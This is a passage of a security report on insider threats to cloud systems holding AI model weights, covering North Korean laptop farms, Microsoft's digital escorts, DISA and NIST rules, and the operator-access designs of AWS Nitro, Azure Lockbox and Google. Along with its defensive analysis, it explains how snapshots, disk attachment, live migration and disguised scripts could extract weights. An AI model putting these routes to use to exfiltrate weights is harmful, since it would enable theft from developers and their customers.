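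The scheme needs helpers in the country where the job is supposed to be. The employer posts a laptop to the helper's home, and the worker controls it from abroad, so the login comes from an ordinary local address. Christina Chapman ran a "laptop farm" of this kind from her house in Arizona. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers use 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies. The scheme brought in more than $17 million.

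She was one of many. In June 2025 American authorities announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. Prosecutors said that in one case someone abroad had opened technical files at a California defence contractor that develops AI equipment. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had infiltrated more than 320 companies in 12 months, up 220 per cent from the year before. In February 2026 a court in Washington sentenced Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who had supplied stolen identities to such workers, to five years in prison.

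Cloud companies are among the targets. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said in December 2025 that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. Bloomberg reported that another had been hired through a contractor as a system administrator. Amazon became suspicious because the worker's keystrokes took more than 110 milliseconds to reach its computers, too long for a laptop in the United States. None of these figures includes workers who went undetected.

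This kind of impersonation is harder for data hall technicians, who have to turn up every day, than for site reliability engineers and support agents who work from home. For the remote jobs, a provider can meet the applicant in person to compare their face with an identity document, take fingerprints, and hand over the laptop and security key.

One meeting may not be enough, though. American prosecutors said in November 2025 that two accomplices had gone to employers' drug tests in place of the overseas workers. An accomplice might also collect a laptop, so the provider should check the worker's face again at irregular intervals, on video and in person, against the picture taken at the first meeting.

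## Supervision without expertise: Microsoft's digital escorts

A cloud provider sometimes needs help from an engineer who has not passed the customer's checks, or whose citizenship bars him from passing them. It can then assign an escort, an authorised person who watches and controls the work. Microsoft used escorts for nearly a decade in repairs to the US Defense Department's cloud systems. Engineers abroad, some of them in China, wrote the commands, and "digital escorts", American staff with security clearances, entered them. The US news organisation ProPublica revealed the arrangement on 15 July 2025.

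### Why Microsoft needed escorts

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency, sets the rules for companies that host the department's data. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (January 2025) sorts the data into four impact levels. Background investigations run from Tier 1, the simplest, to Tier 5.

| Impact level | Data | Who may have access | Minimum investigation |
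|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other uncontrolled information | Anyone, including foreigners | Tier 1 |
| 4 | Sensitive information that the government restricts but does not classify | US citizens, nationals and "US persons", mainly permanent residents | Tier 2 |
| 5 | The same, plus unclassified national security systems | As for level 4 | Tier 2, or Tier 4 for people who can reach customers' data |
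| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | US citizens | Tier 3, or Tier 5 where misconduct could do worldwide or government-wide damage |

Microsoft used escorts at levels 4 and 5, where some of the data directly supports military operations. DISA's rule for those levels reads "No Foreign persons may have such access", and many of Microsoft's engineers worked in India, China and the European Union.

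Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with federal officials, told ProPublica that the department had suggested hiring Americans to maintain the federal cloud. He thought the labour costs would make moving to the cloud too expensive for the government, and he described escorts as "the path of least resistance". A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy said they had opposed using escorts as too risky, and that Crowley and Tom Keane, then the head of Microsoft's cloud platform, dismissed the concern. Crowley did not recall the discussion, and Keane did not respond to ProPublica.

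Microsoft began using escorts around June 2016, when it announced that it had federal approval to handle some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. It found the first escorts through contacts at the defence company Lockheed Martin and later used staffing firms.

### One repair, from ticket to command

A typical repair, as ProPublica describes it, had five steps:

1. A Microsoft cloud product needs support, and an engineer in China files a ticket to take on the work.
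2. An escort in the United States picks up the ticket.
3. The two meet on Microsoft Teams, and the engineer briefly explains the job, such as changing a firewall, installing a bug fix or reading logs to find a fault.
4. The engineer sends the escort the commands.
5. The escort copies them and pastes them into the federal cloud, with limited inspection.

A harmful instruction could enter at the fourth step and take effect at the fifth. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, gave the example of a script (a file of commands that a computer runs in order) named "fix_servers.sh". If the script did something malicious, he said, the escorts "would have no idea". Even an escort who could read the script might miss the danger, because a few innocent-looking lines can download a second file that does the damage. On an AI cluster, a script presented as a storage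 repair could also copy a checkpoint to another account.

The foreign engineers also received information, because an engineer can't diagnose a fault without error messages, settings and some idea of how the system fits together. People involved in the work told ProPublica that these engineers learned the kind of granular detail about the federal cloud that hackers could exploit. An engineer who did nothing wrong during sessions could still have passed these details to a government.

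Microsoft said its global staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". That seems accurate in the sense that the engineers could not type commands themselves, and the restriction had some value. They could not explore the system on their own, and they lost their connection when the escort ended the session. Erickson said escorts were mainly there to stop engineers from seeing passwords, customer data and personal information, and recognising a password on a screen takes little training. But an engineer's command has the same effect when an escort pastes it as when the engineer enters it directly.

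### The escorts' skills, pay and number

Insight Global, a staffing firm that supplied escorts to Microsoft, advertised for one in January 2025. The main requirement was a Secret clearance from the Defense Department. The advertisement listed specific technical skills as "highly preferred" or "nice to have" and offered $18 to $28 an hour, according to ProPublica's later account of its reporting. The reporters also found more than 100 people whose professional profiles mentioned the firm or the job. Most had recently left the military, which had already given them security clearances.

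A current escort at Insight Global told ProPublica anonymously that the firm's team had about 50 members and handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers and developers in China. That averages fewer than 20 a month per escort, so the work from China alone left enough time to look at each command, though the team may also have served engineers in other countries. The escort complained that they lacked the knowledge to judge the commands: "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

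The escort said that the training did not make up for the lack of expertise, and that experience on the job didn't help much because the work varied so widely. Someone who has watched twenty firewall changes may notice an odd one, but that experience is little help when the next ticket concerns a database or a faulty update.

Insight Global replied that it tests every candidate's technical abilities in interviews and provides training, and that a clearance is only "one piece of the puzzle". ProPublica has strong evidence of how the firm recruited, including the advertisement itself, but weaker evidence of how well the escorts did the job. The latter comes mainly from the anonymous escort, Erickson and a former Lockheed Martin project manager who had doubted from the start that such low pay would attract people with the "right eyes". Nobody has published a test in which escorts tried to identify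 harmful commands.

Microsoft could probably have afforded a much better qualified team of escorts, even if replacing all its foreign engineers with Americans was not feasible. Fifty escorts working 2,080 hours a year at $18 to $28 an hour earn between $1.9 million and $2.9 million, and Microsoft had won federal cloud business worth billions of dollars.

Several people warned that the arrangement was dangerous. The anonymous escort raised the problem with Microsoft over several years, as recently as April 2025. Tom Schiller, who had worked briefly for Insight Global as a software developer, contacted a Defense Department hotline and members of Congress in 2024. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three others connected with the firm. In August 2024 the office closed the case and passed the information to DISA's management.

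### Microsoft's other safeguards

Microsoft did not claim that the escort was its only protection. It said it assumes that anyone with access to its live systems can pose a risk, whatever their location or role, and it pointed to several additional controls:

- An internal review called Lockbox, in which a Microsoft employee in the United States checks whether a request is safe. Microsoft would not explain how it works.
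- Automated code reviews, meant to detect vulnerabilities quickly and keep them out.
- Audit logs, a record of activity in the system that could alert Microsoft or the government to a problem.

Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the escort scheme, considered these controls strict enough to keep the risk minimal. Erickson added that the foreign engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

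Lockbox is the most important item on the list, because a skilled reviewer there could have supplied the expertise that the escort lacked, depending on what the reviewer saw. Someone who approves a request to "update the firewall" may not see the commands that arrive an hour later on Teams. Microsoft's statement does not make clear whether the automated reviews covered the commands that escorts pasted or only Microsoft's own software.

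Extra checks help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the escort, Lockbox and the automated review each miss 20 per cent of harmful commands, and that one check's misses have nothing to do with another's. Then the share of harmful commands that get past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

If the escort notices nothing, the share of harmful requests that get through rises from 0.8 to 4 per cent. If the same disguise defeats all three checks, the share is 20 per cent. An engineer who has used the process for months has a good chance of finding such a disguise, because he knows which requests go through without questions.

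Audit logs help only after a command has run. Erickson described a similar limit on the escorts. They could end a session and report it if they became suspicious, but their presence could not prevent harm and only gave Microsoft a witness and a recording. When asked whether a malicious update would be caught, the anonymous escort said "Absolutely", but had "No idea" whether it would be caught before it did damage. If model weights are stolen, discovering the theft later does not recover the copy.

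### The half of the rule that Microsoft met

Escorts have long supervised repairs inside restricted government offices. NIST's rules for them are in SP 800-53, the catalogue that also contains the screening requirements. The official text of control MA-5, given in FedRAMP's *Maintenance*, requires an organisation to verify that anyone who maintains a system without an escort holds the required access authorisations. For everyone else, the organisation must appoint supervisors with "required access authorizations and technical competence to supervise the maintenance activities".

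A supervisor therefore needs both the right to be there and the ability to follow the work. A stricter version of the control, for maintenance staff who lack clearances or are not US citizens, likewise requires an escort who is "fully cleared" and "technically qualified". NIST's discussion of MA-5, reproduced on Open Security Architecture (a website that catalogues such controls), ties the competence to the particular maintenance being supervised, so general computer skills would not be enough.

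Microsoft's escorts had the required clearances but, on ProPublica's evidence, many lacked the required technical competence. One reason may be that an employer can prove clearance with a certificate, whereas neither MA-5 nor its discussion names an exam or a number of years that would prove competence. Similarly, when a supervising administrator at level 5 grants someone just-in-time access, meaning access for one task and a limited time, DISA's January 2025 guide specifies a Tier 4 investigation for the supervisor and Tier 2 for the subordinate, but not what the supervisor has to know.

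Erickson objected to a higher standard on practical grounds. When something goes wrong deep inside a cloud service, he said, only the people who work on that service know how to fix it. An escort with that knowledge could make the repair himself, and the company would not need the engineer abroad.

This overstates what supervision takes. An engineer may have to understand the whole service and spend days finding a fault, while a supervisor has to understand what the proposed commands will change, which is usually quicker, and can refuse anything he can't follow. The provider can make his task easier by requiring a plain explanation of every line, running the commands first on a test system that holds no customer data, and keeping a library of scripts that qualified staff have reviewed. An escort with modest skills can safely run a script from the library if software confirms that its hash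 matches the reviewed version. Only new commands would then need an expert, and one expert could serve many escorts.

This would slow urgent repairs, because a new fault often needs commands that nobody has written before. An AI developer whose training run has stopped will be tempted to let the escort paste whatever the engineer sends.

### What Microsoft told the government

Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts to the government and that the government had approved them. When ProPublica asked DISA about the scheme, a spokesman who had asked more than three dozen people replied, "Literally no one seems to know anything about this". John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, had not heard of it either.

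ProPublica later obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted to DISA, dated 28 February 2025. The plan is 125 pages long and mentions escorts about two-thirds of the way through. It says that a screened operator "provides escorted access" whenever people without screening request access to the government cloud. It doesn't mention China or foreign engineers, or say that the operator might be a staffing firm's contractor. An official who read the passage could reasonably have thought it referred to people such as new employees in Seattle waiting for clearance.

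Sherman thought the department had failed to ask Microsoft a question precise enough to cover everything it prohibited, but he also said Microsoft should admit the arrangement was wrong. DISA shares some of the responsibility, because its officials reviewed and accepted the plan and could have asked who the unscreened people were and where they worked.

Microsoft paid an outside company, Kratos, to assess it every year, as the federal system allows, and Kratos might also have asked questions. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but never directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee described the assessments as paying for the desired outcome. Kratos "vehemently denies" this and points to the body that accredits it. Kratos did not say whether its assessors knew that the unscreened staff could be foreigners.

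ProPublica later reported that Microsoft had also used China-based staff, under digital escorts, to maintain its Government Community Cloud, where parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments keep sensitive but unclassified data. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has used this cloud for investigations and litigation. Microsoft confirmed the escorting and said it had disclosed it to FedRAMP, but would not say whether the disclosure documents mentioned China.

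Amazon Web Services and Oracle told ProPublica that they use no support staff in China for federal customers. Google said its public sector business has no digital escort programme. These statements cover only government work, so a private AI developer would have to ask each provider who maintains its cluster and from where. The Microsoft case suggests asking for the employer, country and background checks of everyone who proposes, approves or runs a command on the developer's machines. If asked only whether it screens its staff, a provider could truthfully say yes without mentioning the people those staff escort.

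The US government has struggled to get clear documents from Microsoft, despite having far more bargaining power than most customers. ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP authorised a different service, GCC High, after its reviewers had complained for years that Microsoft could not fully explain how it protected data there. FedRAMP attached a warning to the approval for agencies considering the service.

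### The response, from July 2025 to late 2026

Microsoft reacted within three days, saying on 18 July 2025 that it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud. It soon announced similar steps for the Government Community Cloud. It did not say whether it would keep using escorts for engineers in other countries. Also on 18 July, the department issued a memo ordering a review of cloud providers' insider-threat programmes, according to GovWin's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors*.

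Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain the department's systems. In August, however, the department told ProPublica that escorted foreigners might be an "acceptable risk" for infrastructure support, depending on their country of origin, if they could only view the work. Late that month, ProPublica reported, Hegseth announced a letter of concern to Microsoft over a "breach of trust". Such a letter is a mild sanction that does not threaten a contract. He also announced a new outside audit of the escort programme and an investigation into whether the China-based staff had put anything harmful into the code.

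In September the department rewrote its cloud rules, according to ProPublica. Only people from "non-adversarial countries" could now work on its cloud, and escorts had to be technically qualified in the system or code concerned. Providers also had to keep logs that identify the escort, the escorted person and that person's country, and record the commands and any changed settings. This fixes a weakness of all escort schemes. When an escort pastes someone else's command, the system normally records it under the escort's account, so an investigator has to use another record, such as the Teams session, to find out who wrote it.

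Congress then put the ban into law in Section 1692 of the annual defence policy act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). ProPublica describes the section as barring people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from "direct or indirect access" to the department's cloud. The word "indirect" matters because Microsoft had defended itself by saying its foreign engineers had no direct access. The defence secretary also had to brief the congressional defence committees by 1 June 2026 and then annually for three years.

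Summaries of the law differ on whom it covers. ProPublica writes in one place of anyone "based in" the four countries, while GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* says it covers their citizens. Under GovWin's reading, the law would bar a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in California, whom the January 2025 guide admitted to levels 4 and 5.

DISA revised its guide again on 30 June 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), an article by a consultancy that helps providers pass these assessments, says the new edition treats all provider staff with access to the systems as administrators and makes Tier 3 the minimum investigation at levels 4 to 6. The edition still allows escorts for people who enter the building but have no electronic access. In InfusionPoints' reading, an escort no longer makes up for a missing investigation for anyone who can log in, run commands,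 see protected information or give technical support.

If that reading is right, the department spent about nine months trying to improve digital escorting, then largely abandoned it for this data. The change won't be immediate, since InfusionPoints expects providers with unchecked staff to record each gap and agree a plan for closing it.

No misuse of the escort system is publicly known. ProPublica found no case in which an escorted engineer attacked a government system. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, wondered whether the access might explain some past breaches, but he offered no evidence. A federal board that investigated Chinese hackers' theft of about 60,000 State Department emails in 2023 blamed security lapses at Microsoft and did not mention escorts. In July 2026, a year after its first story, ProPublica said the Pentagon would not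 comment on whether the Pentagon's investigation had found anything. As of late October 2026, neither the results of that investigation nor those of the outside audit seem to be public. The department may have found nothing or may have classified what it found.

### When visitors to a data hall need an escort

An escort in a building mostly solves a different problem, because the visitor has to be near the machines but often has no reason to use them. DISA's January 2025 guide gives the example of cleaners and building maintenance staff who work in server rooms and have no electronic access. At levels 4 and 5 they need either a Tier 2 investigation or an escort, and at level 6 either a Tier 3 investigation or an escort. If the servers are in a shared space, the investigation for level 6 staff must be at least as strict as the one required for unescorted entry to that space.

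An escort needs little technical knowledge to supervise a cleaner. A cleaner has no reason to open a cabinet or plug anything in, so anyone can see when he does something wrong. A field engineer replacing a faulty part is much harder to supervise, because his job is to open the server and attach equipment. NIST's discussion of MA-5 notes that manufacturers and vendors may need privileged access with little or no notice, and it suggests temporary credentials that work once or for a very short time.

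A field engineer can also go from physical to electronic access during one visit. Replacing a fan only involves touching the machine, but if he then connects a laptop to run diagnostics, he can execute commands on it. Under InfusionPoints' reading of the 2026 guide, an escort would cover the first task at a Defense Department site but not the second.

No such rule applies to most private AI clusters, so the developer has to specify in its contract which visitors need an escort, who provides one and what the escort must know. In a colocation building, the escort is often a guard or technician who works for the building's owner, so the developer would be relying on one outsider to watch another. It can send its own employee instead if one is nearby when a part fails.

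### What an escort can see during a component swap

Someone watching a visiting engineer replace a network card in a server that holds a copy of a model could see much of what might go wrong, but not all of it.

| Stage | What an attentive escort can notice | What the escort is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | No work order, or tools and parts that are not on it | A bribe or a threat behind a real appointment |
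| Opening the server | The wrong rack or machine | Whether the reported fault was genuine |
| Removing the old card | A second part, such as a drive, that leaves with it | Data or settings still stored on the card |
| Fitting the new card | A serial number that differs from the delivery note | Altered firmware or an added chip in a card with the right label |
| Testing | An unexpected laptop or USB drive | What the diagnostic program reads, copies or changes |
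| Departure | A device left in a port | A change that takes effect at the next restart |

Most of the middle column consists of comparisons. A guard can match a serial number against a list, photograph the ports before and after, and count the drives. These tasks suit an unskilled escort better than judging whether the engineer's behaviour seems normal. With a list of permitted equipment, the guard who followed the security consultant Robert Masse would not have needed to judge Masse's explanation of the device.

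The comparisons also require the escort's full attention, so one escort cannot watch three engineers at three racks. A provider that wants to save money on escorts will be inclined to try it anyway. A second authorised person would help guard against a dishonest escort, which is the purpose of the two-person rules in some draft standards for AI clusters.

The stricter version of NIST's MA-5 control protects data with more than an escort. Before an uncleared person starts work, the organisation must wipe all volatile memory, and remove or disconnect every non-volatile storage device and secure it. An engineer who then opens the server has no drives to steal or copy, even if his escort understands little of the work. But FedRAMP's Class C baseline, one of its standard sets of requirements, includes only the escort part of this version, so a provider can meet that baseline with the drives still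 in place.

In an AI cluster the full procedure is practical for some repairs. The provider has to take the server out of service anyway to change most internal parts, and authorised staff can remove its drives first. The procedure works less well when a drive has failed, because it may not respond to an erase command. The safe course is then to keep the drive and destroy it, even if the manufacturer wants it back under warranty. Firmware chips are more difficult to protect because many are soldered to the board, so staff can't remove them before a repair visit. Where an organisation cannot clear or remove a component, NIST leaves it to choose other controls.

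For firmware, the obvious choice is to check it after the engineer has left. The provider can keep the repaired server away from the rest of the cluster, and from any model weights, until its hardware root of trust has verified the software on the main board and the new card. This check can still miss tampering, because the root of trust does not measure the firmware on many components, and a chip added to a cable may run no software that the root of trust could measure.

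## Removing the operator's login: the AWS Nitro System

Under an escort scheme, an outside engineer works on the customer's system while someone watches. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says it eliminated such sessions by building servers that its own staff cannot log in to, a design called the Nitro System. According to AWS (2024), Nitro underlies every virtual server that EC2, its server rental service, has launched since the beginning of 2018, including those with AI accelerators.

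### What ordinary administrative tools can do

On a conventional cloud, an engineer could steal a customer's data with the same commands he uses for repairs. Five of them matter most to someone who wants model weights:

- Take a snapshot. The software copies a virtual machine's disk, and on many systems its memory too, into a file. If the machine was loading a model at the time, the file may contain readable weights.
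- Attach a disk. Many cloud disks are on the network rather than inside the server, so an engineer can connect a customer's disk to a machine of his own. He can read it there unless it is encrypted with a key he lacks.
- Move a running machine. The hypervisor copies the machine's memory to another server while it keeps working, then copies whatever changed in the meantime, and finally pauses it for a moment and restarts it in the new place. Whoever controls the destination has all the memory. Two terabytes take 160 seconds at 100 gigabits a second.
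- Open a console. The engineer sees the machine's screen and can type, even when its network connection has failed. Combined with a restart in recovery mode, this can give him administrator rights.
- Replace firmware. The change can survive a reinstallation of the operating system.

Accelerators make some of this harder. A virtual machine with directly attached GPUs usually can't be moved while it runs, and an ordinary snapshot leaves out the GPUs' memory. But the weights normally pass through the server's memory on their way to the accelerators, so the engineer can wait until the customer next loads the model.

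Most of these powers come from the management system that runs beside the hypervisor on a conventional cloud server. This system has privileged access to the hardware, according to AWS's documentation. In Xen, an open-source hypervisor that AWS used before Nitro, it is called Dom0. Anyone who can log in to it as administrator can normally reach every virtual machine on the server.

### How Nitro takes the tools away

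AWS replaced the management system with separate hardware and a much smaller hypervisor. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the Nitro Cards as small computers inside the server but separate from the main board, where customers' programs run. The cards carry and encrypt network and storage traffic. The unencrypted keys exist only in the cards' protected memory, which AWS says neither its operators nor programs on the main board can read.

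One card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and the systems that manage EC2. It checks its own software each time it starts, and if it finds a change, AWS takes the server out of service.

A second component, the Nitro Security Chip, extends these checks to the main board. When the server starts, the chip stops the main processors and the BMC from running until the Nitro Controller has verified their firmware. It also sits on the fast connection between the BMC and the main processor, so on servers in use AWS can block that path into the main system.

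The Nitro Hypervisor divides memory and processors among virtual machines and assigns devices to them, but does little else. It has no network software and no shell (a program that accepts typed commands), so someone who exploited a bug in it would find few tools and no direct path out. Nitro's components also don't open outgoing connections. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, they wait for a command, carry it out and return the result.

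Staff manage the servers through administrative APIs, a fixed set of requests that the Nitro Controller accepts. An engineer can send a request to stop a virtual machine, for example, but no request returns the contents of its memory. Each request requires a short-lived token that works only for certain machines, and AWS logs every attempt, including failures.

| Ordinary power | On a Nitro server | What an attacker might still use |
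|---|---|---|
| Take a snapshot | No staff request reads a machine's memory | A stolen customer login, which can often copy disks |
| Attach a disk | Staff cannot read the keys of encrypted disks | A disk that the customer left unencrypted |
| Move a running machine | No staff request moves data to where staff could read it | A flaw in the hypervisor |
| Open a console | Staff cannot log in; customers can open a console on their own machines | A stolen customer login |
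| Replace firmware | Servers accept only signed software from an automated service | A harmful update with a valid signature |

Nitro has no effect on a stolen customer login, such as one that a deceived support agent has reset for an impostor.

Removing the operator's login also makes rare faults harder for AWS to debug. AWS says its engineers cannot investigate such a fault on the server where it happened and have to reproduce it, at the customer's request, on separate debugging hardware. This could seriously handicap an AI developer, since some faults may appear only when thousands of accelerators work together.

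### NCC Group's review of the design

At the end of 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to examine its claims about Nitro. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the German edition of the resulting report, describes a review that took several months. The review covered the administrative APIs, the staff who can use them, how AWS develops and deploys them, and whether there was any other way into the servers.

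The reviewers interviewed several of AWS's most senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer. They read internal design documents and watched demonstrations over screen share. They did no practical testing and did not examine in detail how AWS had implemented any component. Under their method, a claim failed only if the design itself could not support it.

They found that the design fully supported all seven of AWS's claims. The first is that there is "no mechanism for a cloud service provider employee to log in" to the host, meaning the physical server, in the English wording given by Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. The reviewers added that they saw no indication that employees could obtain equivalent access. The other claims are that:

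- administrative APIs cannot reach customers' content
- employees cannot read the server's own storage or encrypted network disks
- employees cannot read encrypted network traffic
- every use of the APIs requires authentication and authorisation
- AWS logs every use
- servers run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly.

Liguori, an AWS vice president, quotes the review's main conclusion, which begins "As a matter of design, NCC Group found no gaps". This conclusion covers only the design. The review excluded physical security, the hypervisor, the cards, the firmware and software on them, and a general assessment of the services that control EC2. These parts implement the design, and a programming error in one of them could allow access that the design forbids. Redford and Kuan write that they cannot guarantee that what AWS built matches what it described.

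The reviewers argue, in part, that AWS has good reason to stop employees from seeing customers' data because allowing it would go against the company's business interests. AWS does have that incentive, but an employee who has taken a bribe has other interests. Ding copied Google's designs even though Google did not want him to.

The review is also relevant to sabotage. AWS chose a design in which a malicious operator would do about as much damage as a minor hardware failure. AWS did this partly by limiting how many machines one person's requests can affect. A dishonest engineer might therefore still interrupt some machines, even if he could not read their data.

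NCC left out the hypervisor, but AWS has since worked on it further. In 2026 it released the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. AWS wrote mathematical proofs that the engine keeps one machine's data from other machines and from unauthorised readers. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, reports that the proof is 330,000 lines long and was checked by a computer. Unlike tests of selected cases, a proof covers every possible sequence of events within its scope.

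The engine's scope is still narrow. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that it launched only on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor, and that the proofs cover the requests that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The proofs depend on the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) working correctly. GPU servers with Intel or AMD processors do not have this protection. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs, which would be a stronger check than interviews.

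### Accelerator memory and the links between chips

Anthropic notes in a paper on confidential inference that model weights have to be readable on the accelerators. AWS's claims extend to this hardware. AWSInsider (2024) quotes AWS as saying that no Amazon employee has a mechanism to access data that customers send to an accelerator or GPU. The statement covers AWS's own Trainium and Inferentia chips and several types of GPU server.

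Accelerators rely on the same protection as the rest of Nitro. The hypervisor assigns the accelerator to one customer's virtual machine, and nobody at AWS can log in to the server to read the accelerator from outside that machine. None of the seven claims that NCC examined mentions accelerators, so the evidence that they are protected is mainly AWS's own statements.

Large models also need many chips, and weights or intermediate results travel between them. In March 2024 AWS and the chipmaker NVIDIA announced plans for servers with NVIDIA's GB200, a combination of ordinary processors and GPUs. The announcement, reproduced in MESA's *AWS and NVIDIA extend collaboration to advance generative AI innovation* (2024), lists encryption in three places:

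- on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs
- between the server's processor and its GPUs
- on the network between servers.

A month later, AWS still described end-to-end encryption into the accelerator as planned for its Trainium2 chip and for servers with NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA says two of its Blackwell products support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs, with NVLink encrypted, at up to 98 per cent of normal speed. However, this protects customers only if the provider turns it on. A developer should ask AWS which links are encrypted on the server type the developer rents, and how to verify the answer. If the model needs more than one server, the developer should also ask about the network between them.

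A developer can check a rented machine's software using EC2 instance attestation, a form of measured boot (AWS, 2025). The developer can set AWS's key service to decrypt the weights only for a machine that started from a disk image the developer measured beforehand. This would stop a machine with altered software from obtaining the weights, even if the developer's own administrator had made the change. The developer must still trust AWS, which supplies both the virtual TPM and the key service.

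These controls leave open what a technician could do with equipment attached to the memory. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says the company strictly controls entry to its data centres, but NCC did not check that claim either.

### Mantle: the same idea inside Amazon's AI service

Some AI developers also let AWS run their models. In Amazon Bedrock, customers send requests to models from several developers, and AWS operates the software that answers them. Removing the login to the physical server isn't enough here, because AWS's Bedrock engineers run the virtual machine that holds the weights, and whoever runs an EC2 virtual machine can normally log in to it.

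AWS addressed this with Mantle, a new design for Bedrock's inference software, which it described in December 2025. *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that AWS operators have no technical means of accessing customer data. Mantle leaves out the usual tools for remote login, accepts only signed software, and uses EC2 instance attestation to verify the machines that handle weights. *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says that all Bedrock models now run on Mantle.

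Another AWS post, *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, says that Mantle also protects model weights. For a developer handing over its model, this is the most important claim. No independent review of Mantle seems to be public, and NCC's report on Nitro is more than two years older.

A ban on operator access also does not limit what the service sends elsewhere on purpose. When AWS added two new Anthropic models to Bedrock in June 2026, the launch terms mentioned an opt-in to data retention. Securosis (2026), a security research firm, objected that Bedrock's value had been its neutral position between customers and model developers. Securosis was writing about customers' data, but a developer has to ask similar questions about its model, including where the service stores and copies the weights as well as who can log in.

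### The people who can change the software

Nitro's restrictions are partly software, and AWS updates that software often. AWS can replace the whole hypervisor while customers' machines keep running, with almost no visible effect on them. This lets AWS fix a security flaw everywhere without asking customers to restart. But a harmful update could also reach a server while the weights are in its memory, and AWS describes no step at which customers approve updates.

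AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* sets out the path that a change has to take:

1. An engineer writes the change. At least one colleague or other stakeholder reviews it, and so does an engineer with long experience of EC2.
2. For significant changes, the EC2 engineers and a separate AWS security team also carry out a security review.
3. The code goes through automatic checks that nobody can bypass.
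4. An automated pipeline builds the software, tests it and signs it. The signing key is available only through this pipeline, which logs each use.
5. AWS installs the update in waves, and abnormal behaviour triggers a return to the old version.

A dishonest engineer would find this much harder than logging in to a server. He would have to disguise the harmful code well enough to get it past two reviewers, or recruit them. Redford and Kuan add that the design is meant to prevent special versions for individual machines. He couldn't send a patch only to one AI developer's servers, so he would have to distribute the code widely with a hidden condition that activated it on the developer's servers, and every extra server would give someone another chance to notice it.

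The signature proves only that the software came through the pipeline. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds disclosed that intruders had inserted a backdoor into an update while its build system was assembling it. SolarWinds signed the update as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A similar attack on Nitro would have to get past AWS's tests and gradual rollout, but code that quietly copies data may not cause a malfunction that triggers a rollback.

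So the important insiders at AWS are the Nitro developers, their reviewers and the people who maintain the pipeline. AWS does not say how many people could change the pipeline. The number who could steal a customer's weights by acting alone should still be far smaller than on a cloud where every on-call engineer can get administrator access.

### Access by approval: Microsoft and Google

Microsoft and Google let customers decide whether an engineer may enter. In Customer Lockbox for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, the customer makes the final decision but has to switch the feature on first. It is different from the internal Lockbox described in connection with the digital escorts, where a Microsoft employee did the checking.

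Suppose an AI developer's virtual machine on Azure keeps crashing. The developer opens a support ticket, and a Microsoft engineer uses standard tools and the service's telemetry to look for the fault. When this fails, he requests more access through Microsoft's just-in-time system. The system checks who he is, how he logged in, what he wants to reach and which rights he needs. A Microsoft manager may also have to approve the request.

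If the engineer needs the customer's data, such as a copy of the machine's memory, the system sends the developer a request. Designated approvers get an email and can see the reason and the proposed duration in Azure's web portal. If they approve, the engineer has access for that period only. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

The approver's decision is difficult because a memory copy from a machine that was serving a model may contain the weights, and a request such as "memory dump needed to diagnose crash" may not mention this. The approver also doesn't see the commands in advance, so he has some of the same difficulty as Microsoft's escorts, although he knows his own system better than they knew theirs.

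He will feel pressure to say yes. If the developer rents 10,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each and the fault stops them all, each hour he delays costs $30,000, and four days without an answer would cost nearly $2.9 million.

Microsoft's documentation lists cases in which the customer gets no request. In an emergency, such as a major outage or a security incident, staff can act immediately to restore the service or prevent data loss. Microsoft calls these events rare and says most don't require access to customer data. An engineer may also come across customer data by accident, for instance while recording network traffic to find a fault. Legal demands for data are another exception. An attacker inside Microsoft would have a reason to make his work look like an emergency. Redford and Kuan report that Nitro, by contrast, has no emergency procedure for bypassing its controls.

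Afterwards, the customer's Azure activity log shows that Microsoft made a request and whether somebody approved it, refused it or let it expire. These entries don't show what the engineer did.

With Access Approval, Google asks the customer for approval before its staff access the customer's content, and the customer can have approvals signed with its own key. A second product, Access Transparency, logs what the staff did. Each entry records the resource, the time, the action and the reason, such as a support ticket number, and usually the country where the employee was. A developer could compare that entry with its own tickets.

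One of the standard reasons for access in Google's logs is a response to a suspected outage, which is initiated by Google's staff rather than the customer. Google also leaves out entries that the law forbids it to disclose.

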